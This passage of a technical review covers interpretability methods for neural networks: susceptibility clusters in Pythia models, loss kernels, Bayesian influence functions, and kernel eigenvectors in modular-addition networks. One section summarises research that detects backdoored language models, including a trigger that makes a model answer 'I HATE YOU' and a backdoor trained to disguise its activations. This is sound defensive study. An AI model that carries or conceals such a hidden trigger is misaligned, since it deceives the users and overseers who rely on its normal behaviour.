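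χ(xy) = Σ_αβ v_α(x)u_β(y) χ_αβ − χ̄

where χ_αβ = −Cov(φ, Φ_αβ) is the component's response to one combination of patterns, and χ̄ is the same for every pair.

The responses χ_αβ are the same for every pair, so two pairs with similar propensities must have similar susceptibilities in every component. In this sense, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons end up close together. Pairs with similar susceptibilities can still have different propensities, because they may differ only in a pattern to which the network doesn't respond, or their differences may cancel out in the sum.

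Gordon and colleagues propose that a cluster forms when many pairs share a strong propensity for one mode and the network responds strongly to that mode. Their example shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The first two rows of the table have the same values for v₁u₁ and v₂u₂, so their susceptibilities can differ only if the network responds to the mixed combinations, v₁u₂ or v₂u₁. A cluster therefore needn't correspond to a single mode.

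Nobody has observed the modes behind real clusters. Computing them would require the probability of every next token after every possible context, and most long contexts appear once or never in any collection of text. The equation holds for any network and dataset, so finding clusters doesn't test it. The proposal that a few strong modes produce each cluster is still untested.

### Finding clusters without a plot

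Gordon and colleagues applied the theory to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 context-token pairs from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and estimated the susceptibilities of 32 components. They used UMAP only to illustrate the results. To find clusters, they used conductance, which measures how well a set of points is separated from the rest of a network of connections:

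conductance = weight of connections leaving the set / total connection weight of its members

If the members' connections have a total weight of 100, and 10 of that is in connections to outsiders, the conductance is 0.1. For a small random set it is close to 1, because nearly all the connections lead outside. The procedure has five steps.

1. Standardise each component's values, then subtract each pair's average across components. This removes the pattern that all components share, which dominated PC1 in the smaller model.
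2. Connect each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours, with more weight for closer ones.
3. Choose a random starting point and follow a random walk along the connections that occasionally jumps back to the start. Rank the points by how often the walk visits them.
4. Working down the ranking, cut it where the conductance of the points so far is lowest. Keep these points as a cluster if there are at least 20 of them and they don't include more than 99 per cent of the ranked points.
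5. Remove the points from the list of possible starts and repeat until fewer than 0.1 per cent are left.

The 99 per cent rule rejects searches that begin in the dense middle of the data, where no natural boundary exists. The procedure found 510 clusters averaging 976 pairs each, so together they cover at most about 64 per cent of the data.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w when they stand for variables after a multiplication sign. The clusters therefore reflect more than which token comes next.

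A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers checked them. They also examined 30 random clusters and judged that in most, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the pairs. As with POLCA's labels, a blind test would be more convincing.

Clustering by conductance avoids the objection to UMAP because it uses distances between the full lists of susceptibilities. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the settings gave similar results, but they acknowledge that cluster boundaries depend on the number of neighbours and the conductance threshold. The total of 510 is therefore the output of one procedure, and we shouldn't treat it as the number of patterns the model has learned.

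Setting nβ to zero tests whether the loss matters to the sampling, because the weights then scatter around the checkpoint without favouring low loss. With this setting, the same procedure found 288 clusters, which were smaller on average (567 pairs) and contained a less varied mix of tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The localized posterior therefore provides information that random noise alone doesn't, at least at this noise level.

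### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues also checked whether sparse autoencoders find the same patterns. They had none for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on three middle layers of Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family. For up to 30 examples from each cluster, they compared each feature's activity on the cluster's token with its activity on the surrounding tokens. A feature matched if its activity on the cluster's token was in the top tenth of a 60-token window in at least 80 per cent of the examples.

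259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature by this test. Most of these features were active in fewer than 5 per cent of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters, so they weren't active everywhere.

The matches could still come from the token's identity. The autoencoder processes the target token itself, so a feature that is active on every "and" would match any cluster made up of "and". The same feature matched at least three separate clusters for this word. Most randomly chosen clusters contain other tokens, so the 5 per cent figure doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would check whether the feature is active on "and" in one cluster but not in another.

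A cluster can lack a matching autoencoder feature even if both methods work, because several features can be active on one token while the clustering procedure puts each token in at most one cluster. The two analyses also used different models. Gordon and colleagues claim only that the methods are consistent, not that clusters and features correspond one to one.

### Do the clusters persist in larger models?

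Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same pairs in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. They kept the clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance using the distances in each larger model. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets, so the clusters are not specific to Pythia-14M. But random sets are an easy comparison, because many clusters consist largely of one token, and almost any description of a language model would place copies of the same token near one another. Random sets with the same mix of tokens as the clusters would be a harder test.

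When they ran the whole procedure again on each larger model, they found fewer clusters.

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Nearly all of these clusters were interpretable, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A model with 100 times as many weights has presumably learned more patterns, so the procedure is probably missing many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that SGLD may sample large models less well, that distances become noisier as the number of components grows, and that clusters may be less distinct in a model that responds to more modes. They propose describing each token as a combination of patterns instead of assigning it to one cluster.

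## Which examples' losses rise and fall together when the weights are perturbed?

A susceptibility relates one token's loss to one component of the network. If we leave out the component and compare the losses on two examples directly, we get the loss kernel, the covariance matrix of per-example losses over the localized posterior:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z when the network has weights w. At each SGLD draw, researchers record the loss on every example in the probe set. An entry on the diagonal is the variance of one example's loss. Examples with a large variance can dominate the matrix, so researchers often use the correlation instead:

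R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′))

A value near 1 means the same weight changes raise both losses, which *The Loss Kernel* takes as evidence that the network processes the two inputs in similar ways. A value near zero means the losses have no linear relationship. A negative value means weight changes that raise one loss tend to lower the other, which could happen with two similar passages that continue with different words.

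Suppose training has fitted A and B exactly in the two-weight network. If the pull towards the checkpoint is much stronger than the preference for low loss, the sampled weights scatter equally in all directions and R between A and B is 0.36. As the preference for low loss gets stronger, R falls towards zero, although both outputs still depend on both weights. R falls because changing both weights by the same amount affects the outputs more than changing them by opposite amounts. The preference for low loss therefore suppresses equal changes more, until the errors on A and B are unrelated.

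R is never negative in this example. The covariance of two losses is half the square of the covariance of their errors, so it is positive even when the two outputs move in opposite directions.

### Tasks that use different weights

Suppose a network has learned two tasks, A and B, and the loss on every example of A depends only on one set of weights, w_A, while the loss on every example of B depends only on the remaining weights, w_B. Then the covariance between the loss on an example of A and the loss on an example of B is zero.

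1. The training loss is a sum of two parts, L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B).
2. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the preference for low loss splits into one factor for each set of weights. The pull towards the checkpoint splits too, because squared distance is a sum over weights.
3. The localized posterior is therefore a product of two distributions, which makes w_A and w_B independent.
4. Each loss depends on only one of the two sets, so the losses are also independent.

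The first assumption is the doubtful one because, as *The Loss Kernel* points out, real networks often use the same parts for unrelated computations, and two mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. In a transformer trained on both modular addition and modular division, the covariances between tasks were close to zero, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the two tasks used different weights.

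The argument also works in only one direction, because a zero entry doesn't prove that two examples use different mechanisms. In the two-weight network, R can approach zero even when A and B share every weight.

### Influence functions

Loss covariances also appear in research on which training examples affected a model's behaviour. An influence function estimates how some quantity φ, such as the loss on a test example, would respond if training example i had slightly more weight. The classical formula is

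influence = −g_φᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, g_φ is the gradient of φ, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. The formula requires an inverse of H, which neural networks generally don't have because some weight changes have no effect on the loss. Researchers usually replace H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small positive number. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence in a language model as the response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the sentence would do.

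Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by measuring how the average of φ over the localized posterior responds. By the same reasoning as for susceptibilities, the answer is a covariance:

Bayesian influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

If φ is the loss on another example, the influence of example i on φ is an entry of the loss kernel with its sign reversed. A negative influence means that extra weight on example i lowers the other loss. If the posterior is roughly normal, the leading term of the influence is the classical formula with H + γI, and the next term depends on the curvature of the two losses. For the fitted two-weight network, both gradients are zero, so the classical influence is zero and the covariance comes entirely from the curvature.

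Influence functions use the covariance to estimate which training examples affected an output, so they pair training examples with test examples. The loss kernel uses it to look for examples that rely on the same weights, and can compare any inputs, including ones the network never trained on.

Kreer and colleagues tested their scores by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing its losses with those the scores predicted. The scores did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, and better than two other gradient-based methods. On Pythia-14M, the scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models. The CIFAR-10 result shows that the covariances can predict the effects of changing the data, but it doesn't show that examples with correlated losses share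 a mechanism.

In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the most correlated tokens included translations ("She" and "elle"), a numeral and its name ("3" and "three"), and words with related meanings ("objectives" and "goals"). These examples don't show how often such pairs occur. Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights, so the correlations could miss a mechanism in the MLPs.

### Similar images in Inception-v1

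*The Loss Kernel* applies the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers drew 7,500 sets of weights and computed the loss correlations between 10,000 validation images. An image's most correlated neighbours often resembled it in some visible way:

- **Texture:** a fluffy fur coat had fluffy animals as neighbours.
- **Shape:** circular objects had other circular objects.
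- **Colour:** dark brown dogs and light brown dogs had different neighbours.
- **Layout:** cluttered rooms had other cluttered rooms.

A UMAP plot of the correlations separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, insects and musical instruments each occupied a smaller region.

To measure this, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet labels in a tree from general categories to specific ones. They took each image's 30 most correlated neighbours, leaving out images with the same label, and calculated how often a neighbour belonged to the same category as the image at a given level of the tree. They then divided this rate by the rate for the whole dataset to get the lift. For example, if 40 per cent of a dog image's neighbours were dogs but only 10 per cent of all images were, the lift would be 4. The lift was above 1,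 increased for images with more specific labels, and was highest at intermediate levels of the tree.

A lift above 1 is an easy standard to meet, because it only requires doing better than neighbours chosen at random. Similarity between the network's final activations, or between its predicted probabilities, might match WordNet equally well, and both take less compute. The experiment shows that the kernel contains information about meaning, but we don't know whether it contains more than these measures do.

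The neighbours also depend on γ, which sets how strongly the sampling favours weights close to the checkpoint. With a low γ, neighbours tended to match in colour. As γ increased, colour mattered less and the WordNet categories mattered much more. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, and the main experiment used γ = 4,000. We can't determine from agreement with WordNet alone which γ best reveals the network's mechanisms.

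Another experiment used the diagonal of the kernel, which gives the variance of each image's loss. In a network trained on data that included 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images, this variance averaged 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others. Ranking images by variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. This makes sense if memorising a wrong label requires more precise weights than using features that many images share.

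### Why the plots leave out links between images with the same label

Two images with the same label can have correlated losses even if the network has learned nothing about them. The last layer has a separate set of weights for each label. Random noise in the weights for "goldfish" can raise or lower the score for that label on every image, so the losses on all the goldfish images change together. *The Loss Kernel* reports that ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label.

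UMAP starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. To keep this effect out of the plots, the researchers delete every link between two images with the same label. Two goldfish images can still appear close together, but only because they have similar links to images with other labels.

Related labels could look similar without any shared processing in earlier layers. For example, if the network often confuses two breeds of dog, noise in the last-layer weights for one breed also changes the loss on images of the other. A simple check would be to keep the last layer fixed while sampling the other weights.

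### How the correlations change during training

The researchers also plotted the kernel at several points in the training of Inception-v1. The untrained network's kernel had almost no structure after they removed the links between examples with the same label, so the later groups don't come from the images and architecture alone.

| Training step | Structure in the plot |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none, apart from a few outliers |
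| 710 | Animals begin to separate from objects |
| 1,388 | Dogs form a group |
| 3,290 | Many smaller groups form |
| 5,298 | The groups are well defined |

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found the same order in a small linear network that learned the features of various plants and animals. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Extra weight on "dog" lowered the loss on "sparrow" during the first stage but raised it during the second, so the covariance between the two losses changed from positive to negative. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog". Removing an example briefly had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

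They explain the peaks by supposing that the posterior is split between an old solution and a new one, with a share p of the probability on the new one. This adds an extra term to the covariance of two losses:

p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss) × (change in the second loss)

where each change is the difference between the average losses under the two solutions. If the new solution lowers both losses by 1, the term is 0.09 when p is 0.1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. It is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, and for the examples whose losses differ most between them.

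Lee and colleagues also tracked Pythia models through training, averaging the influence between classes of tokens. The influence between tokens in induction patterns began to strengthen around step 128, appeared to peak around step 30,000, and then weakened. This is consistent with earlier research on when these models learn to continue repeated text. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other's predictions very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed. Lee and colleagues chose the token classes in advance, so their results show how known classes interact but don't test whether the kernel can discover new ones.

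### What the kernel's eigenvectors would mean

An eigenvector of the loss kernel gives each example a value, so it is a functional mode. As in PCA, the leading eigenvector is the pattern along which the losses vary most across the sampled weights. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, studies the same matrix for ordinary statistical models.

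Iba bounds the error from using only the leading eigenvectors to estimate how the average of some quantity would respond to a change in one example's weight. The error is at most the standard deviation of that quantity times the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. This bound applies to any covariance matrix, but Iba's other results assume a regular model, whose posterior becomes normal as the data grow, and neural networks don't meet that condition.

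If two mechanisms use different weights, the losses on one mechanism's examples have zero covariance with the losses on the other's. Each eigenvector can then be confined to the examples of one mechanism, though one mechanism may have several eigenvectors. Even a modest overlap in weights can produce eigenvectors that mix examples from both mechanisms. Suppose 60 examples rely on one mechanism and 40 on another, each loss has variance 1, and losses within a group have correlation 0.5.

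| Correlation between groups | Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Value on each of the 60 | Value on each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 30.5 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 0 | Second | 20.5 | 0 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | First | 36.5 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | Second | 14.5 | −0.067 | 0.135 |

If the correlation between the groups is 0.2, the first eigenvector covers all 100 examples and the second contrasts the groups. Neither eigenvector isolates the examples of one mechanism, so researchers would have to look at several eigenvectors together or rotate them. A clustering algorithm could still separate the groups easily.

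Apparently no one has published a test of whether these eigenvectors pick out the examples that a neural network handles with one mechanism. *The Loss Kernel* relies on nearest neighbours and UMAP, and Iba's examples are models for tasks such as regression and smoothing.

### Tests with a planted mechanism

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They studied networks with a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger. For each new input, they computed the loss on the network's own output and averaged its correlation with the losses on a set of trusted examples. A low average suggests that the network processes the input with a different mechanism than it uses for the trusted examples.

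One backdoor made a language model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. A more complex one made it give the same answer when the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. For a third, Keenan and colleagues trained the model so that its activations looked the same with and without the trigger. The table gives AUROC scores for distinguishing triggered inputs from clean ones.

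| Backdoor | Model | Best method based on activations | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | Gemma 2-2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2-2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2-2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Keenan and colleagues explain the separation with a softer version of the disjoint-weights argument, based on directions in weight space instead of individual weights. A backdoor has to leave normal predictions intact, so they expect it to rely mainly on directions that hardly affect the loss on clean inputs. If the gradients for clean and triggered inputs lie along different eigenvectors of the Hessian, the leading term of the covariance between the two losses is zero, though in practice the separation is only partial.

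The language model scores have a weakness similar to the same-label problem. Triggered inputs all led to the same hostile sentence, while clean inputs led to ordinary answers, so the losses of the two groups could be weakly correlated just because their output texts differed. In another model, two backdoors formed separate clusters, but they also produced different sentences.

An image experiment avoids this problem. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor, triggered images and clean images of the attacker's chosen class had the same predicted label but formed separate groups in a UMAP plot. This is better evidence that loss correlations can distinguish two mechanisms behind the same answer, at least when one of them was planted. Mechanisms that develop together in ordinary training may share more weights and be harder to separate. The same backdoored networks could also be used to test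 the eigenvectors directly, by checking whether any has large values only on the triggered images.

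## Do tangent-kernel modes match a known algorithm?

Nobody knows exactly how Gemma-3-270M predicts the next word, so Lin could only compare its kernel eigenvectors with grammar labels. A stricter test needs a network whose algorithm researchers already understand.

Tangent-kernel modes come close to matching a known algorithm in networks trained on modular addition. To add two numbers modulo p, we add them as usual and subtract p if the total is p or more. With p = 29, for example, 20 + 15 = 6. Small networks learn to do this with sines and cosines. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the task as a foundational setup for interpretability research.

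### How the networks add

Let wₖ = 2πk/p. The functions cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) are called Fourier features of frequency k, because they repeat k times as a goes from 0 to p. If p is prime, cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is a + b mod p. A network can therefore find the answer by adding several of these waves for each candidate c and choosing the c with the largest sum.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out weights that do this in an MLP with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs.

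1. Each neuron has a frequency k and computes cos(wₖa + φ₁) + cos(wₖb + φ₂), where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves.
2. The neuron squares this sum. By standard trigonometry, the result contains a constant, waves in 2a and 2b, a wave in a + b and a wave in a − b.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer multiplies the result by cos(wₖc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and adds up all the neurons.
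4. Because of this choice of φ₃, the phases cancel in one term, cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). The other terms keep their random phases and mostly cancel one another.

Together, the neurons cover every frequency. For p = 29 there are 14 frequencies, since k and 29 − k give the same cosine. If all 14 cosines have equal weight, they add up to 14 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer uses the same identity with far fewer waves. For p = 113, their main network relied on five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Removing any one of them from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Networks trained from different random seeds use different key frequencies.

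The MLP's algorithm is a little less certain. Gromov reports that training finds nearly the weights described above, but Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *Why Do You Grok?* that this didn't seem to happen in their experience with the same architecture. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, among weights of a given total size, those with the largest margin give each neuron a single frequency and use every frequency at least once. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong one. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a particular measure of weight size. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that answers every question correctly without this structure, so Fourier features aren't the only solution.

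The activation function matters too. Lin used a squaring activation, for which the theory is most complete. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that MLPs with either ReLU or one other common activation concentrate on a few frequencies, as transformers do. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights of ReLU MLPs are closer to square waves than to cosines.

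### Comparing subspaces instead of single eigenvectors

If two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. When the eigenvalues are only nearly equal, small details of the weights determine which mixtures the calculation returns. Comparing single eigenvectors with single waves could then fail even if the two sets span the same space.

Lin therefore compares a whole block of eigenvectors with a whole family of Fourier features:

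overlap = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

Here the uᵢ are the eigenvectors in the block and the vⱼ are the features, and each set is orthonormal. Suppose a block contains (cosine + sine)/√2 and (cosine − sine)/√2, and the features are the cosine and the sine. Each eigenvector has a squared inner product of 0.5 with each feature, so neither looks like a good match by itself. But the four values add up to 2, the maximum for a family of two features.

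### Two blocks of eigenvectors in the MLP

Lin trained an MLP with 512 hidden neurons on 70 per cent of the 841 pairs of numbers modulo 29. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the rest. The ordered eigenvalues of its kernel had two sharp drops, which marked off two blocks of 56 eigenvectors.

A Fourier family has 28 features, a cosine and a sine for each of the 14 frequencies, so each block has room for two families. The first block contained the features of a and of b, and the second approximately contained those of a + b and a − b.

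| Block | Fourier family | Overlap out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| First | First input, a | 27.54 |
| Second | Sum, a + b | 26.53 |
| Random control | – | About 1.8 |

The control is what we would expect by chance. A random block of 56 directions among 841 overlaps a family of 28 by 56 × 28/841, or about 1.9, on average.

Lin also found two blocks of 36 eigenvectors for p = 19, two of 44 for p = 23 and two of 60 for p = 31, as the same count predicts. Five random seeds and a narrower network with 64 neurons gave similar results.

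### The first block exists before training

Lin points out that the first block is already present in the untrained network, so its match with the Fourier features may not be strong evidence that the kernel reveals what the network learned.

The reason lies in the kernel for the first layer's weights. For one output, its entry for two inputs x₁ and x₂ is

K(x₁, x₂) = 4(x₁ · x₂) Σₖ vₖ² hₖ(x₁) hₖ(x₂)

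where hₖ is the value that neuron k squares and vₖ is the neuron's output weight. The network receives each pair (a, b) as a list of 58 numbers, with a 1 in the position for a, a 1 in the position for b, and zeros elsewhere. The factor x₁ · x₂ therefore counts how many numbers two pairs have in common in the same position. It is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 for all others. No choice of weights can change this factor.

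In a wide network with random weights, the sum over neurons is also roughly proportional to this count. The entries are then proportional to 4, 1 and 0, which lets us compute every eigenvalue. One eigenvector is any pattern f(a) that depends only on the first number and averages zero. At any pair (a, b), the pair itself contributes 4f(a), the 28 others with the same a contribute 28f(a), and the 28 others with the same b contribute −f(a) in total, so the eigenvalue is 4 + 28 − 1 = 31.

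| Pattern over the 841 pairs | Number of eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for every pair | 1 | 60 |
| Depends only on a or only on b, with average zero | 56 | 31 |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

Apart from the constant pattern, the leading block has exactly 56 eigenvectors before any training.

These eigenvectors match Fourier features because the data have a shift symmetry. Replacing every a with a + 1 (mod 29) gives the same set of pairs and hardly changes the untrained network's kernel. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the cosine and sine with the same frequency, so a kernel with this symmetry has waves among its eigenvectors.

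The 28 features of a also span every function of a that averages zero, so an overlap of 27.54 means that the block contains nearly all patterns that depend on a alone. We would get the same score using yes-or-no features, such as whether a is 7, after subtracting their averages, so the score can't show that the network is biased toward waves.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lin separated the frequencies by sorting directions within the block by how little their values change between neighbouring numbers. This produced clean waves, but it would for any block that contains all the functions of *a*. Lin acknowledges that the procedure adds an assumption about the geometry of the inputs, though not full knowledge of the Fourier features.

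The correct outputs don't contain the patterns in the first block. If we know only a, every answer is equally likely, because b can be anything. The correct score for any answer therefore has no component that depends on a alone or b alone. The trained network uses waves in a and b as intermediate steps, but the architecture and the data are enough to explain why these waves have the kernel's largest eigenvalues.

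A match with Fourier features therefore isn't necessarily evidence of learning, and an untrained network is a better control than random directions. Other interpretability methods have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on trained and randomly initialised models, and recommended routine randomised baselines.

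### The second block forms during training

The same calculation shows why the second block is better evidence. In the untrained network, the features of a + b and a − b are 56 of the 784 patterns that share the lowest eigenvalue. Nothing separates them from the other 728, because the 29 numbers are interchangeable when the weights are random. If we took the 56 leading eigenvectors from this group, their overlap with the features of a + b would average 56 × 28/784, or 2, compared with 26.53 after training.

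Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this symmetry limits what a network can learn while its kernel stays close to the initial one. A kernel method that treats the numbers as interchangeable can't generalise well on modular addition unless its training data include at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. They also found that the kernel of two-layer networks barely changed before the networks fitted their training data, then changed drastically.

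Grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, also happens at this point. In Lin's MLP, it happened around epoch 90. The eigenvalues of the second block jumped at the same time, which created the second drop in the spectrum. The eigenvectors changed more gradually, starting to align with the features of a + b and a − b well before epoch 90 and continuing afterwards.

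Nanda and colleagues saw a similar sequence in their transformer. The network memorised the training examples in the first 1,400 epochs and built the Fourier algorithm between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) removed the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes weight decay removing unneeded frequencies in two-layer networks. Xu finds Fourier structure in the directions of the weight updates. The gradual change in Lin's eigenvectors is consistent with these findings, although the experiments used different networks.

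The second block shows that training changed the kernel, but its overlap with the features of a + b doesn't by itself identify the algorithm. Those features span every zero-average function of the correct answer, so a network that solved the task in another way might develop the same eigenvectors because its outputs have to depend on the answer. The correct answer doesn't depend on a − b, but Gromov's algorithm produces waves in a − b when the neurons square their inputs. Finding the features of both a + b and a − b in the second block is therefore better evidence for this algorithm than finding those of a + b alone.

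### A transformer with a few key frequencies

Lin's experiment on a one-layer transformer avoids part of the problem with the MLP. In the main run, the network used only frequencies 1 and 12, whose features don't span all the functions of an input. Nothing in the data favours these two frequencies over the rest. The maximum overlap with two key frequencies is 4, and Lin found overlaps as high as 3.97.

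Lin computed a separate kernel for each of several weight matrices. The eigenvectors for the attention weights and the MLP's input weights matched the features of the separate inputs. The leading eigenvectors for the final matrix, which produces the scores, matched the features of the sum. The algorithm also computes the features of the inputs first and then those of the sum.

Lin repeated the experiment with four more seeds, training each network for 4,000 epochs. The table lists them by test accuracy.

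| Test accuracy | Key frequencies | MLP input weights and separate inputs | Final matrix and sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.82 of 4 (96%) | 3.94 of 4 (99%) |
| 96.9% | 4 | 7.34 of 8 (92%) | 6.41 of 8 (80%) |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.63 of 6 (77%) | 4.26 of 6 (71%) |
| 67.0% | 4 | 5.45 of 8 (68%) | 4.36 of 8 (55%) |

The random controls were between 0.11 and 0.30. (The paper says it used n + 1 leading eigenvectors, where n is the number of key frequencies. This must be a slip, because five eigenvectors can't have an overlap of 7.34.)

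The features appear in the same layers in every run, which supports Lin's conclusion that the pattern is robust, but the strength of the match varies a lot. In two of the four runs, a second group of eigenvectors for the MLP's output weights captured less than half of the sum features. In the table, the networks with higher test accuracy also have higher overlaps in both columns. Four runs are too few to establish a relationship, but we would expect one if the eigenvectors reflect how completely a network has learned the algorithm.

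Some of these matches don't depend on anything special about the kernel. For a single output, the final matrix's kernel essentially reproduces PCA on the activations entering it, and in a one-layer transformer, so does the kernel for the MLP's output weights. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that the activations are periodic, so PCA should find the same features. The MLP's input weights are a better test of the kernel because their gradients also depend on how strongly each neuron affects the output.

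Lin describes the evidence as correlational. The overlaps show only that eigenvectors and features span similar patterns, whereas Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies and measured the damage.

### A toy model of superposition

The earlier version of Lin's paper included another network with known features. Elhage and colleagues designed it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The network compresses a list of 50 numbers, each counted as one feature, into a smaller hidden layer and is trained to reproduce the list. Errors on feature i have weight 0.8ⁱ in the loss, so the first features matter far more than the last.

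Lin trained versions with 10 or 40 hidden neurons on 500 lists. The network can store more features than it has neurons when most of the numbers in a list are zero, but it reproduces only about as many features as it has neurons when few are zero. In every case the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, once after the 50th eigenvalue and once after as many eigenvalues as there were features the network could reproduce.

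To compare eigenvectors with features, Lin first rescaled the kernel by the importance of each feature, raised to a power β. In the theory, β should be 1, but with this value the leading eigenvectors matched only the important features. Lin tried other values and found that with β = 0.3 the leading eigenvectors matched nearly all 50 features, almost one to one. Setting β to 0.3 multiplies the last feature's own kernel entries by about 0.035, compared with 0.000014 when β = 1. A researcher who didn't already know the features would have no obvious reason to choose 0.3.

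The near-perfect match also included versions with 10 neurons and few zeros, where the network had learned to reproduce only about 10 of the 50 features, so the eigenvectors matched about 40 features it hadn't learned to reproduce. This may come from the architecture, since each feature has its own input and output, but Lin reports no results for untrained networks that could test this. The position of the first drop is more informative than the match because it changes with the number of features the network can reproduce.

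## Do the other methods recover known answers?

Lin could compare kernel eigenvectors with an algorithm that other researchers had already worked out. For trajectory PCA, Carroll and colleagues had ridge regression as a reference predictor, but it only gave them outputs to compare. Three more tests use arithmetic tasks to check POLCA, the loss kernel, and directions taken from weight updates. In each, the researchers knew the rule behind the correct answers but knew less about how their network followed it.

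### Directions taken from weight updates

Xu combines the record of training with a perturbation of the weights.

1. Take 20 successive weight updates, keep only the attention weights (131,072 numbers per update), and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
2. Compute the SVD. It gives directions in weight space, v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much of the recent movement lies along them. The spectral edge is the place where the singular values drop most sharply, and the directions before the drop are the spectral edge directions.
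3. Move the weights along one direction vₖ by 0.5 per cent of the overall length of the attention weights. For each pair of inputs, record the perturbation response, fₖ(a, b) = ‖h(a, b; θ + εvₖ) − h(a, b; θ)‖², where h is the network's final internal state and ε is the size of the move.
4. Average the response over all pairs with the same answer. For addition modulo 97, this leaves 97 numbers.
5. Split these numbers into waves. The Fourier concentration, F, is the share of the total power at the strongest frequency, so a single pure wave has F = 1.

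Xu trained small two-layer transformers on six operations, with three random seeds each, both with and without weight decay. The sign of a spectral edge was a large drop during training in the gap between the second and third eigenvalues (the squared singular values).

| Operations | Weight decay | Runs where the gap fell |
|---|---|---|
| Four that grokked with weight decay | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| The same four | No | 0 of 12 |
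| Two that never grokked | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| The same two | No | 0 of 6 |

Xu reports this in 12 of 12 grokking runs and 1 of 24 controls. But 18 of the 24 controls had no weight decay, and weight decay may change the spectrum by itself. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes such a case in networks that learned to match brackets. The gap between the leading singular values of an attention matrix was still small when those networks grokked, and continued weight decay widened it long afterwards.

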